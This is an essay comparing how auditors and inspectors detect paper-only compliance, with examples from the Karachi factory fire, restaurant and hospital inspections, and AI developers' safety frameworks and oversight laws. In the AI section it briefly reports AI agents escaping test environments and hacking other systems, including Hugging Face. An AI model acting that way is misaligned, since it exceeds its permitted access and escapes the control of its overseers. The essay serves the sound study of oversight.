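# How auditors and regulators tell substantive compliance from paper compliance, and what would work on AI developers

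## What paper compliance is and why documents alone cannot reveal it

Paper compliance means meeting a rule in documents and formal procedures but not in practice. Substantive compliance means following the rule or promise in practice, whether or not anyone is looking. Financial auditors, workplace-safety inspectors and environmental regulators all have to tell the two apart, usually from outside and with far less information than the organisation they are judging. Anyone who oversees a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds some of the most capable AI models of the day, has the same problem, because these companies' safety promises reach outsiders mostly in documents the companies wrote.

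On 20 August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, a private standard that covers health and safety, wages, working hours and child labour. *Q & A* (2012), by Social Accountability International, the New York non-profit that created the standard, confirms the date. The factory burned 22 days later, on 11 September. An early inquiry counted 259 deaths and later reports 262, according to the *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group. A federal report found that the building had no fire alarms, that grilles covered the windows and that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked.

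RINA never visited the factory. It had delegated the inspection to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA, which audited the factory between 25 June and 5 July, as The New York Times reported in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012). Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, visited in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company considering buying from the factory, and found a locked fire exit each time. In July, managers also gave him forms on which employees had supposedly confirmed their safety and evacuation training. When he asked the employees, they said they had never had the training or signed the forms.

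A stitching supervisor told the newspaper that managers put up first-aid boxes before inspectors came and stored them away afterwards. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accountability for the Ali Enterprises Factory Fire* quotes a man who had worked at the factory for five years and remembered fire extinguishers appearing only on the days of auditors' visits. Survivors also recalled lying to auditors about their working conditions because they had been threatened with dismissal.

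Who or what started the fire is still unsettled. An anti-terrorism court sentenced two activists of the MQM, a political party, to death for arson, and the Sindh High Court upheld the sentences in 2023. Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted both in June 2026 and on 7 October refused to review that judgment, as Abbasi (2026) reports in *SC dismisses Sindh govt's review pleas in Baldia factory fire case*. Arson would not excuse the exits, because a fire door has to open whatever the cause of the fire.

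RINA has never accepted that it did anything wrong. Labour and victims' groups filed a complaint in 2018 under the guidelines for multinational companies published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and RINA answered that it had performed the audit according to the accreditation rules. If it did, that is worse for auditing than negligence would be, because it means auditors can follow the procedure and still pass a building with locked exits. In a letter of March 2013, the company pointed to photographs of emergency exits and evacuation plans. The photographs were good evidence that the exits existed, but not that they would open at six in the evening with some 660 people in the main building.

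### Why organisations keep paper and practice apart

The standard explanation comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that much of an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, written policies and procedures) reflects outsiders' ideas of what a proper organisation has, and only loosely fits the needs of the work. Adopting the structure gives the organisation legitimacy, which brings money, customers and some protection from blame. But following it to the letter often reduces output, and dropping it would lose the legitimacy. So managers "decouple" the structure from the work. They keep it in place for outsiders to see, while staff work as the job seems to require. This arrangement lasts as long as everyone assumes good faith and nobody inspects too closely.

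This account predicts that a structure will spread faster than the practice behind it wherever outsiders reward organisations for having the structure and find the practice expensive to check. This can happen without anyone lying or meaning harm. Ali Enterprises fits this pattern. When Shaikh confronted the owners about the locked exit and other problems, they told him they had their SA8000 certification and added, "Whether you pass us or fail us, that's your issue."

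American criminal law created a similar reward in 1991, when new sentencing guidelines offered lower fines to companies with an "effective compliance program". The discount could reach 95%, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018), and an industry of consultants, software and training packages grew up to supply the programmes. Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, calls a programme "paper" if it appears effective but lacks substance. Obvious examples are a hotline that employees cannot reach and a generic manual unrelated to the company's business.

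Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) refined the theory by separating two gaps that Meyer and Rowan's account tends to treat as one. In a gap between policy and practice, an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In a gap between means and ends, it carries the rule out, often at real expense, but the activity does little for the rule's purpose. Bromley and Powell thought that outside pressure for accountability shifts organisations from the policy–practice gap towards the means–ends gap. A company under scrutiny will hold the training sessions and fill in the logs, but whether these achieve anything is harder to answer, and fewer people ask.

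In one survey that Soltes cites, for example, half of the responding firms judged their staff training by its completion rate. He compares this to rating a teacher by the number of exam papers that come back. A firm can accurately report a 95% completion rate even if the employees who completed the course learned nothing from it.

Whole programmes can miss their purpose in the same way. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, argues that large organisations build their programmes around whatever the authorities have been punishing, such as bribery, money laundering and antitrust offences, and that these priorities often do not match a particular firm's main risks. Among her examples is HSBC, which paid $1.256 billion under a 2012 agreement to resolve a money-laundering case. A year after the agreement expired, the bank agreed to pay more than $100 million over fraud. Repeat penalties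 are at most suggestive of a hollow programme, because a very large bank will eventually break some rule even with a good one.

Either gap could occur at an AI company. Its safety framework is a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A hurried team might skip a test the framework requires. Or the team might run the test every time, exactly as written, but use questions too easy or too narrow to reveal the dangerous capability.

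### Honest error and fraud

Two other conditions produce a mismatch between records and reality, and an overseer who confuses them with paper compliance will pick the wrong tool.

Honest error is the milder problem. For example, a technician misreads a gauge, or a clerk enters a figure in the wrong column. The staff are trying to follow the rule and have no reason to hide anything, so an inspector can announce the visit, ask questions and mostly believe the answers. Repeating the measurement will usually find the mistake.

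In fraud, someone fabricates a record to deceive. The training forms at Ali Enterprises look fraudulent, if the employees told Shaikh the truth. Reading more documents would not have helped him, because a competent forgery is consistent with the rest of the file. He found the problem by talking to the people named on the forms, whom the managers had not prepared.

Paper compliance is hard to detect because every document in the file may be genuine. A company may really have a fire policy, a safety officer and a schedule of drills, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that it is ready for a fire. To test that conclusion, an inspector has to watch the work when nobody has prepared for a visit, or hear about it from the people who do it. Even watching the work is not enough when staff follow the procedure correctly but the procedure doesn't achieve its purpose. Only an outcome indicator,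 a measure of the harm or result the rule is meant to affect, will reveal that failure.

Real sites mix these conditions, and inspectors do harm when they confuse them. Treating mistakes as fraud teaches staff to hide their mistakes. An inspector who takes fraud for a mistake sends the company a list of missing paperwork, which the company then supplies.

### What prosecutors and auditors ask

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is a guide for prosecutors who must decide how to treat a company after an offence: whether to charge it, how large a penalty to seek, and whether to impose reporting duties or an outside monitor. It was still guiding such assessments in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential*. It rests on three questions:

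1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, which is to say, does it have enough resources and authority to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

A prosecutor can answer much of the question about design by reading documents. Assessing resources and authority requires more investigation, into budgets, staffing and who can overrule whom. Paper compliance is designed to make a programme look as if it works in practice, and some of the guide's detailed prompts are meant to test whether it does. For instance, prosecutors may ask whether the company tests its hotline by tracking a report from start to finish, and whether it has evaluated the effect of training on employees' behaviour.

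Soltes rightly complained that the first public version of the guide, from 2017, listed questions without saying what a satisfactory answer would be, and many firms treated it as a handbook anyway. He shows how easily a true answer can mislead by omission. Asked whether it disciplines wrongdoers, a company reports that it punished nine people last year. That is strict enforcement if nine people broke the rules, but not if fifty did and the nine were the most junior and brought in the least revenue. Companies may not know the answers themselves, either. In a survey of compliance officers that Soltes cites, 70% of firms tried to measure the effect of their programmes, but only half of those, about a third of all firms, were reasonably confident that they were measuring it properly.

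Financial auditors instead assess controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch failures, such as a required sign-off, a filter or a test before release. They distinguish design effectiveness, which is whether a control would work if people followed it, from operating effectiveness, which is whether people did follow it and it worked over a period.

A company might require two managers to approve any payment above $10,000. To test the design of this control, an auditor reads the rule, follows a payment or two through the system and looks for ways around the rule. If a clerk can split an $18,000 payment into two of $9,000, the design is bad even if everyone obeys the rule. To test the operation, the auditor samples payments from across the year and checks that two managers approved each one before the money left. A well-designed control that people don't carry out is a small case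 of Bromley and Powell's gap between policy and practice. Faithfully following a badly designed control comes close to their gap between means and ends.

An inspector can often settle a question of design in one visit, such as whether a building has enough exits. Questions of operation concern every shift in the year, and a visit on a known date samples only one, which the company has had weeks to prepare.

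### What a clean report is worth

How much a clean audit report should reassure anyone depends more on how often the same method would have passed a bad firm than on the report itself. The numbers in the following calculation are all invented.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms (20%) are hollow, meaning that their compliance exists only on paper, and the other 800 are honest. One audit method catches 60% of the hollow firms, while another, which firms can prepare for, catches only 10%. Both wrongly flag 5% of the honest firms, which gives the following results.

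| | Method catches 60% | Method catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow firms flagged | 120 | 20 |
| Hollow firms passed | 80 | 180 |
| Honest firms flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Honest firms passed | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a passed firm is hollow | 80 / 840 = 9.5% | 180 / 940 = 19.1% |
| Chance that a flagged firm is hollow | 120 / 160 = 75% | 20 / 60 = 33% |

If *h* is the share of firms that are hollow, *c* the share of hollow firms that are caught, and *f* the share of other firms that are wrongly flagged, the chance that a firm with a clean report is hollow is *h*(1 − *c*) / [*h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

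A clean report from the stronger method roughly halves the chance that a firm complies only on paper. With the weaker method, a clean report lowers a buyer's suspicion only from 20% to 19%, and two out of three accusations fall on honest firms. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, a clean report carries no information. A review of documents alone has a catch rate near that level, because a written policy, a training log and a signed form look much the same in a firm that complies only on paper as in an honest one.

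Repeating a weak audit doesn't help much either. With these numbers, it would take about sixteen clean reports from the weaker method to provide as much reassurance as one from the stronger, even if each audit were an independent chance to catch the firm. The audits aren't independent, because a factory that hangs up extinguishers for one visit will hang them up for the next, so the second clean report adds little to the first. An overseer gains more by adding a method that the firm would have to defeat in a different way.

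Outside the classroom, nobody tells the overseer the catch rate, but an auditor's record of approvals may give a hint. RI&CA's inspections led to 118 SA8000 certificates in Pakistan between 2007 and 2012, while Bureau Veritas, a larger auditing firm, awarded 46 over a period twice as long. The New York Times found monitors who thought this was suspicious. RI&CA may have had more customers, but auditors paid by the firms they audit also have a reason to be lenient.

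Auditors and regulators in older fields catch more paper compliance by inspecting without notice, repeating the control or test themselves, checking disclosures against records made for other purposes, interviewing staff, protecting those who report problems, measuring outcomes, and keeping inspectors on site. Several of these methods could have uncovered problems at the factory in Karachi, where fire extinguishers were missing on an ordinary day and Pakistan's social security register listed only 268 of about 2,000 workers.

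## What AI developers have promised and what outsiders may check today

Frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them, whereas an inspector at Ali Enterprises could look up what SA8000 required of a fire exit in a standard written by an outside body. Most of the twelve frameworks examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, which leaves outsiders little to check.

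### Six kinds of promise

The firmer promises fall into six kinds, according to what a company would have to do to break them. The examples in the table come from four documents in force in late 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its main safety framework, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit new laws. Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in April 2026.

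A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a package of protections against theft and misuse.

| Promise | Current example | What would break it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Google DeepMind runs "early-warning evaluations" for dangerous capabilities | Releasing a model untested | Whatever results the company publishes |
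| Apply a safeguard above a capability threshold | OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks | Deploying with the safeguard missing or too weak | How the public product behaves when someone tries to misuse it |
| Secure the weights | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Letting the controls lapse | Nothing, unless a theft comes to light |
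| Monitor internal use | Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development work centrally and have AI search the logs for trouble | Gaps in the logs, or alerts that nobody reads | Only the company's own account |
| Report incidents | OpenAI has a procedure for investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them externally | Keeping quiet | The report, or a complaint from whoever suffered the harm |
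| Pause if safeguards fall short | Anthropic will delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Carrying on regardless | Release dates, but not the training that came before |

Outsiders may be able to see that a promise applies but not whether the developer has kept it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. Outsiders therefore learned almost at once that the promise might apply, but they could not inspect the safeguards, which were inside the company.

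The promises about security and monitoring leave outsiders the least evidence to check, and they are also leniently worded. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, so a theft by a skilled employee would not have broken the promise as it then stood. The central logging is part of Anthropic's plans for AI that can automate AI research. The company sets out such plans more fully in a "roadmap". It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

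Evidence sometimes reaches outsiders by accident. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). No published framework would have given outsiders access to those emails.

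### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation.

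The fine makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. When OpenAI launched its governance framework, it likewise explained that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law now requires. A reviewer should therefore check which document a promise is in, because breaking one made only in the voluntary document may carry no fine.

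New York's RAISE Act also builds on published frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill. It also describes two California measures from the same year: SB 813, which starts work on standards for auditors, and AB 1405, which bars anyone outside a new state registry from auditing AI. Virginia has so far only asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors.

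In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission can inspect the product on sale but not its development, which most of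 the six promises cover.

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand evidence from AI developers without an AI-specific law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The agency is relying on its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that tells customers it runs a safety test but doesn't run it may have deceived them, even if no law required the test.

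### The White House accord

When the Trump administration presented its accord with the AI industry on 29 September 2026, the vice president made clear that it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It calls for internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, outside auditing, and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

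The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

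These pledges remain voluntary, and they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. If its board doesn't meet in January, the company still hasn't broken its pledge, because it promised only to aim for a meeting that month.

### Reviewing procedure and reviewing substance

A reviewer checking procedure asks whether a promised test took place before release, whether the right officer approved the result and whether the board received it. A reviewer checking substance asks whether the test was hard enough to reveal the danger and how seriously the testers tried to get the model to show what it could do.

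Anthropic has promised regular outside review only of its procedures. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The clause specifies "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues found the same limit in 2025. Anthropic kept the limit when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version containing that limit was still current on 2 December, according to its website.

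A review of this kind would catch lapses like those Anthropic has itself reported. In October 2024 the company listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its policy during the first year. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in some evaluations it had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step.

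Anyone could find the late evaluations by checking dates. The missing techniques matter more, because without them a dangerous model can look harmless, and a reviewer checking procedure would notice their absence only if the policy named them. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes evaluations worse.

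Anthropic has a second kind of outside review, which examines substance more closely. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and argues that their benefits justify the risks. An external reviewer can receive a nearly complete version and publish an opinion on the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, must approve the choice of reviewer.

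This review is compulsory if the Trust asks for one. Without a request, it is compulsory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research and the published version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether the redactions go that far.

Even then, the reviewer mainly examines a report that Anthropic wrote. Under the policy, the reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information and is well argued, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering questions. The policy does not require the reviewer to attack a safeguard or to compare the internal logs with what staff did. A company could therefore pass both reviews, one of whether it followed its steps and the other of how well it argued, without any outsider testing whether its protections work.

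### Forms a compliance review could take

In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) expect such reviews to make companies keep more of their promises and to give staff, investors and the public some assurance that they do. They also say reviews could expose sensitive information, add costs and damage the company's reputation. Borrowing practices from other industries could reduce these risks but would not remove them.

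A company that wants a review has to settle six questions, on Homewood and colleagues' account:

1. Who conducts it?
2. What sources of information may the reviewer use?
3. How does the reviewer judge compliance?
4. What do outsiders learn about the result?
5. How do the findings affect development and release?
6. When does the review happen?

For each question, the paper offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer. Answering each question separately is useful because a review can be ambitious in one respect and empty in another. For example, a distinguished reviewer who sees only documents that the company has selected can assess only those documents.

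Anthropic's clause on its yearly review sets the timing and limits the standard to procedure. It requires a third party to do the work but doesn't specify what that party may see, whether anyone will publish the result, or what happens if the result is bad. The December pledges under the White House accord leave even more open. They specify when a company must hire its auditor and when it hopes its board committee will meet, but they leave nearly everything that would make the audit informative to the contract.

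A yearly reviewer also has to establish which promises applied on which day, because a developer may revise its policy several times between reviews. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, but it publishes each version with a record of the changes, so a reviewer can trace them. Stelling and colleagues warn that when a company keeps no such record, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

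### Promises kept, weakened and broken

Researchers working from public documents have mostly measured what companies promise and disclose, which is easier than measuring what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight pledges they had made to an earlier administration, beginning in 2023. On the pledge to report publicly about their models, the average score was 64%, with Anthropic at 100% and Apple at 14%. At least 14 companies had published a list of inappropriate uses, but only five had earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, which take much more work than writing such a list and may turn up something embarrassing.

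Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%, but a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have reached 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The researchers scored whether the text contained a commitment, not how good it was, so a company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing what it does. They also caution that written commitments may not reflect practice.

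The most recent of these studies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The three leading companies all earned their highest grades for sharing information, the area where public documents are most reliable. The institute concluded that the public messaging of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed so much from what their companies did that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice.

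Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. One of them, Mistral, objected that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need. These are good reasons to treat the exact grades with caution. The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The objections matter less for that finding, because anyone can check it by comparing the old texts with the new.

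Anthropic's change is the best documented. In its original policy, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay only in particular circumstances, such as when it has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold.

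Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the employee who led the policy's rewrite took significant responsibility for the change and accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if other developers did not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions.

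Anthropic could have made the same argument about competition in 2023, when it made the promise, though the argument may well be right. The episode also shows a weakness in any review that checks a company against its current policy. Anthropic withdrew the old pledge openly and followed its own rules for changing the policy, so a reviewer checking procedure would have nothing to report.

Public records show that AI developers have kept some of their promises, though most of those that outsiders can confirm were promises to produce a document. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

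### Why developers limit access

Anthropic gives four reasons for removing material from its public Risk Reports: trade secrets, personal privacy, legal duties such as export controls, and the danger that someone could exploit the details. These are reasonable grounds for not publishing everything, but much weaker grounds for refusing access to a reviewer who is bound to secrecy. Anthropic's own rules largely reflect this difference. When an external reviewer examines a Risk Report, the company may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

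The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss when a reviewer needs access to systems as well as to a report, because secrets can leak through each additional person with access. Anthropic also points out that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and calls its own version an experiment. President Trump, defending self-policing in September, said that the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to examine them. That difficulty is at least as good a reason to train better examiners as it is to forgo outside examination.

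Some developers have begun to ask for closer scrutiny. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies accept outside evaluators into their development work, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving such evaluators access like an employee's. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could still become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies also had to fix the faults that evaluators found. Neither the September accord nor the December dates came with any way to make companies fix those faults.

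## Inspecting without notice

Managers at Ali Enterprises could put out fire extinguishers for the auditors because they knew when the auditors were coming. An unannounced inspection, on a date the inspected party cannot predict, leaves no time to stage the site, so an inspector who comes on random dates sees a fair sample of ordinary days.

Surprise inspections also affect compliance on days when no inspector comes. Suppose that following the safety rules costs a factory $200 a day, or $50,000 over 250 working days, and that an inspector comes once a year. With a week's notice, the factory can comply for just five days, spend $1,000, pass the inspection and save the other $49,000. A bigger fine for violations would not change this, because the factory would never have to pay it.

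If the visit could fall on any working day, each day of cutting corners still saves $200 but carries a 1-in-250 chance of a fine. Complying every day becomes cheaper once the fine exceeds $50,000, or $100,000 if the inspector misses half of violations. If the fine is trivial, the inspector still gets a more accurate picture of the factory by arriving unannounced, but the factory has little reason to change.

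### The rule against warnings

American workplace-safety law makes an unauthorised warning a crime. Under OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections*, a regulation of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, inspectors may give notice in only four situations:

1. There is an apparent imminent danger, and notice would help the employer remove it quickly.
2. The inspection would work best after business hours or needs special preparation.
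3. Notice is necessary to make sure that representatives of the employer and employees, or other people the inspector needs, are present.
4. The agency's area director decides that notice would make an effective and thorough inspection more likely.

Except in emergencies and other unusual circumstances, the notice cannot exceed 24 hours. An employer who receives it must promptly tell the employees' representative. Anyone who gives notice without authority faces up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The fourth exception could cover almost anything, so the 24-hour limit is important. It leaves an employer time for quick fixes, such as unlocking a fire exit, but not for major work, such as building a new exit.

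### What a warning hides

Comparing announced with unannounced inspections can mislead, because an agency may reserve unannounced ones for the businesses it already distrusts. The economist Matthew Makofske avoided this problem by studying restaurants in Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls, where a health inspector may visit several in one trip. The first restaurant has no warning, while the others have time to hear that an inspector is in the building.

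*Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (Makofske, 2021) compares each restaurant's results on days when it was first in the inspector's order of visits with its results on days when it was later. When restaurants were first, inspectors gave them 21% more demerits and cited them for 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. The working version of the paper (Makofske, 2020) covers 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. The gap in demerits was 46% before controlling for differences between restaurants and other factors, so more than half of the raw difference came from something other than surprise.

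The restaurants inspected later had an average of 84 minutes' warning, which was enough time to remind staff to wash their hands but not to replace plumbing. Surprise inspections found 26% more lapses in procedure, but only about 5% more of the faults that nobody could fix in a day, such as broken refrigeration or pests. Because tired inspectors might also find less later in the day, Makofske repeated the analysis using only those later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift, and the result held.

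Makofske's earlier study of Los Angeles, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (2018), found a smaller effect. Restaurants had about 8% more violations, and 16% more of the most serious ones, on days when they were the only place inspected at their site. The records did not show the order of inspections, so he had to count even the first restaurant inspected as forewarned when an inspector visited several at one site. The figures therefore probably understate the effect.

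The pandemic allowed a test of what happens when businesses start to receive notice of inspections. In May 2020, Maricopa County, Arizona, began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by scheduled video call. Inspectors continued to visit most other kitchens unannounced. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

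An inspector on video cannot look behind the fridge, so video inspections might find fewer violations only because the inspector sees less of the kitchen. Makofske therefore started with five rules that staff had to show they were meeting, on camera, with a thermometer or chemical test strips. Video inspections found 53% fewer violations of those rules, but violations returned to their earlier level when surprise visits resumed. Staff had apparently corrected the problems for the call and then gone back to their old habits.

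Across all the rules, video inspections found 39% fewer violations. On the first surprise visit afterwards, inspectors found 25% more than before the switch, which suggests that kitchen staff had also made less effort while they could expect advance notice. Pandemic strain might explain some of this rise, but by the second surprise visit, violations weighted by severity were close to their old level, which fits reduced effort better than pandemic strain.

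### Whether anyone is safer

An inspection report with fewer violations matters little if nobody is better off. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared deaths among Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of an unannounced inspection with deaths among those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

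Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41% to 5.93%. Infections and the other safety measures in the study did not change significantly, so what the staff did differently remains unknown.

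This result is encouraging about the value of vigilance, but it is a problem for inspectors. The hospitals did not know the date beforehand, but once the inspectors arrived, everyone knew, and the hospitals were more careful than usual for the rest of the visit. The inspectors therefore probably got their most accurate picture in the first hours.

Workplace inspections seem to have a more lasting effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because the selection was random, the drop can't be explained by inspectors going where accidents had just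 happened. But the study compared inspection with no inspection, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from surprise.

### Predictable dates

Unannounced inspections can still be predictable if their dates follow a pattern. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many of its air-pollution monitors run only one day in six, and it published the schedule a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used daily measurements from a NASA satellite to examine air pollution on the other five days.

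Between 2001 and 2013, the air around monitors that ran one day in six had 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the temptation to cheat was greatest, after a month in which the county's pollution was above the annual limit. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a one-in-six monitor shut down.

Local governments may also have responded to the monitoring schedule. They face penalties when their air fails the standard, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running.

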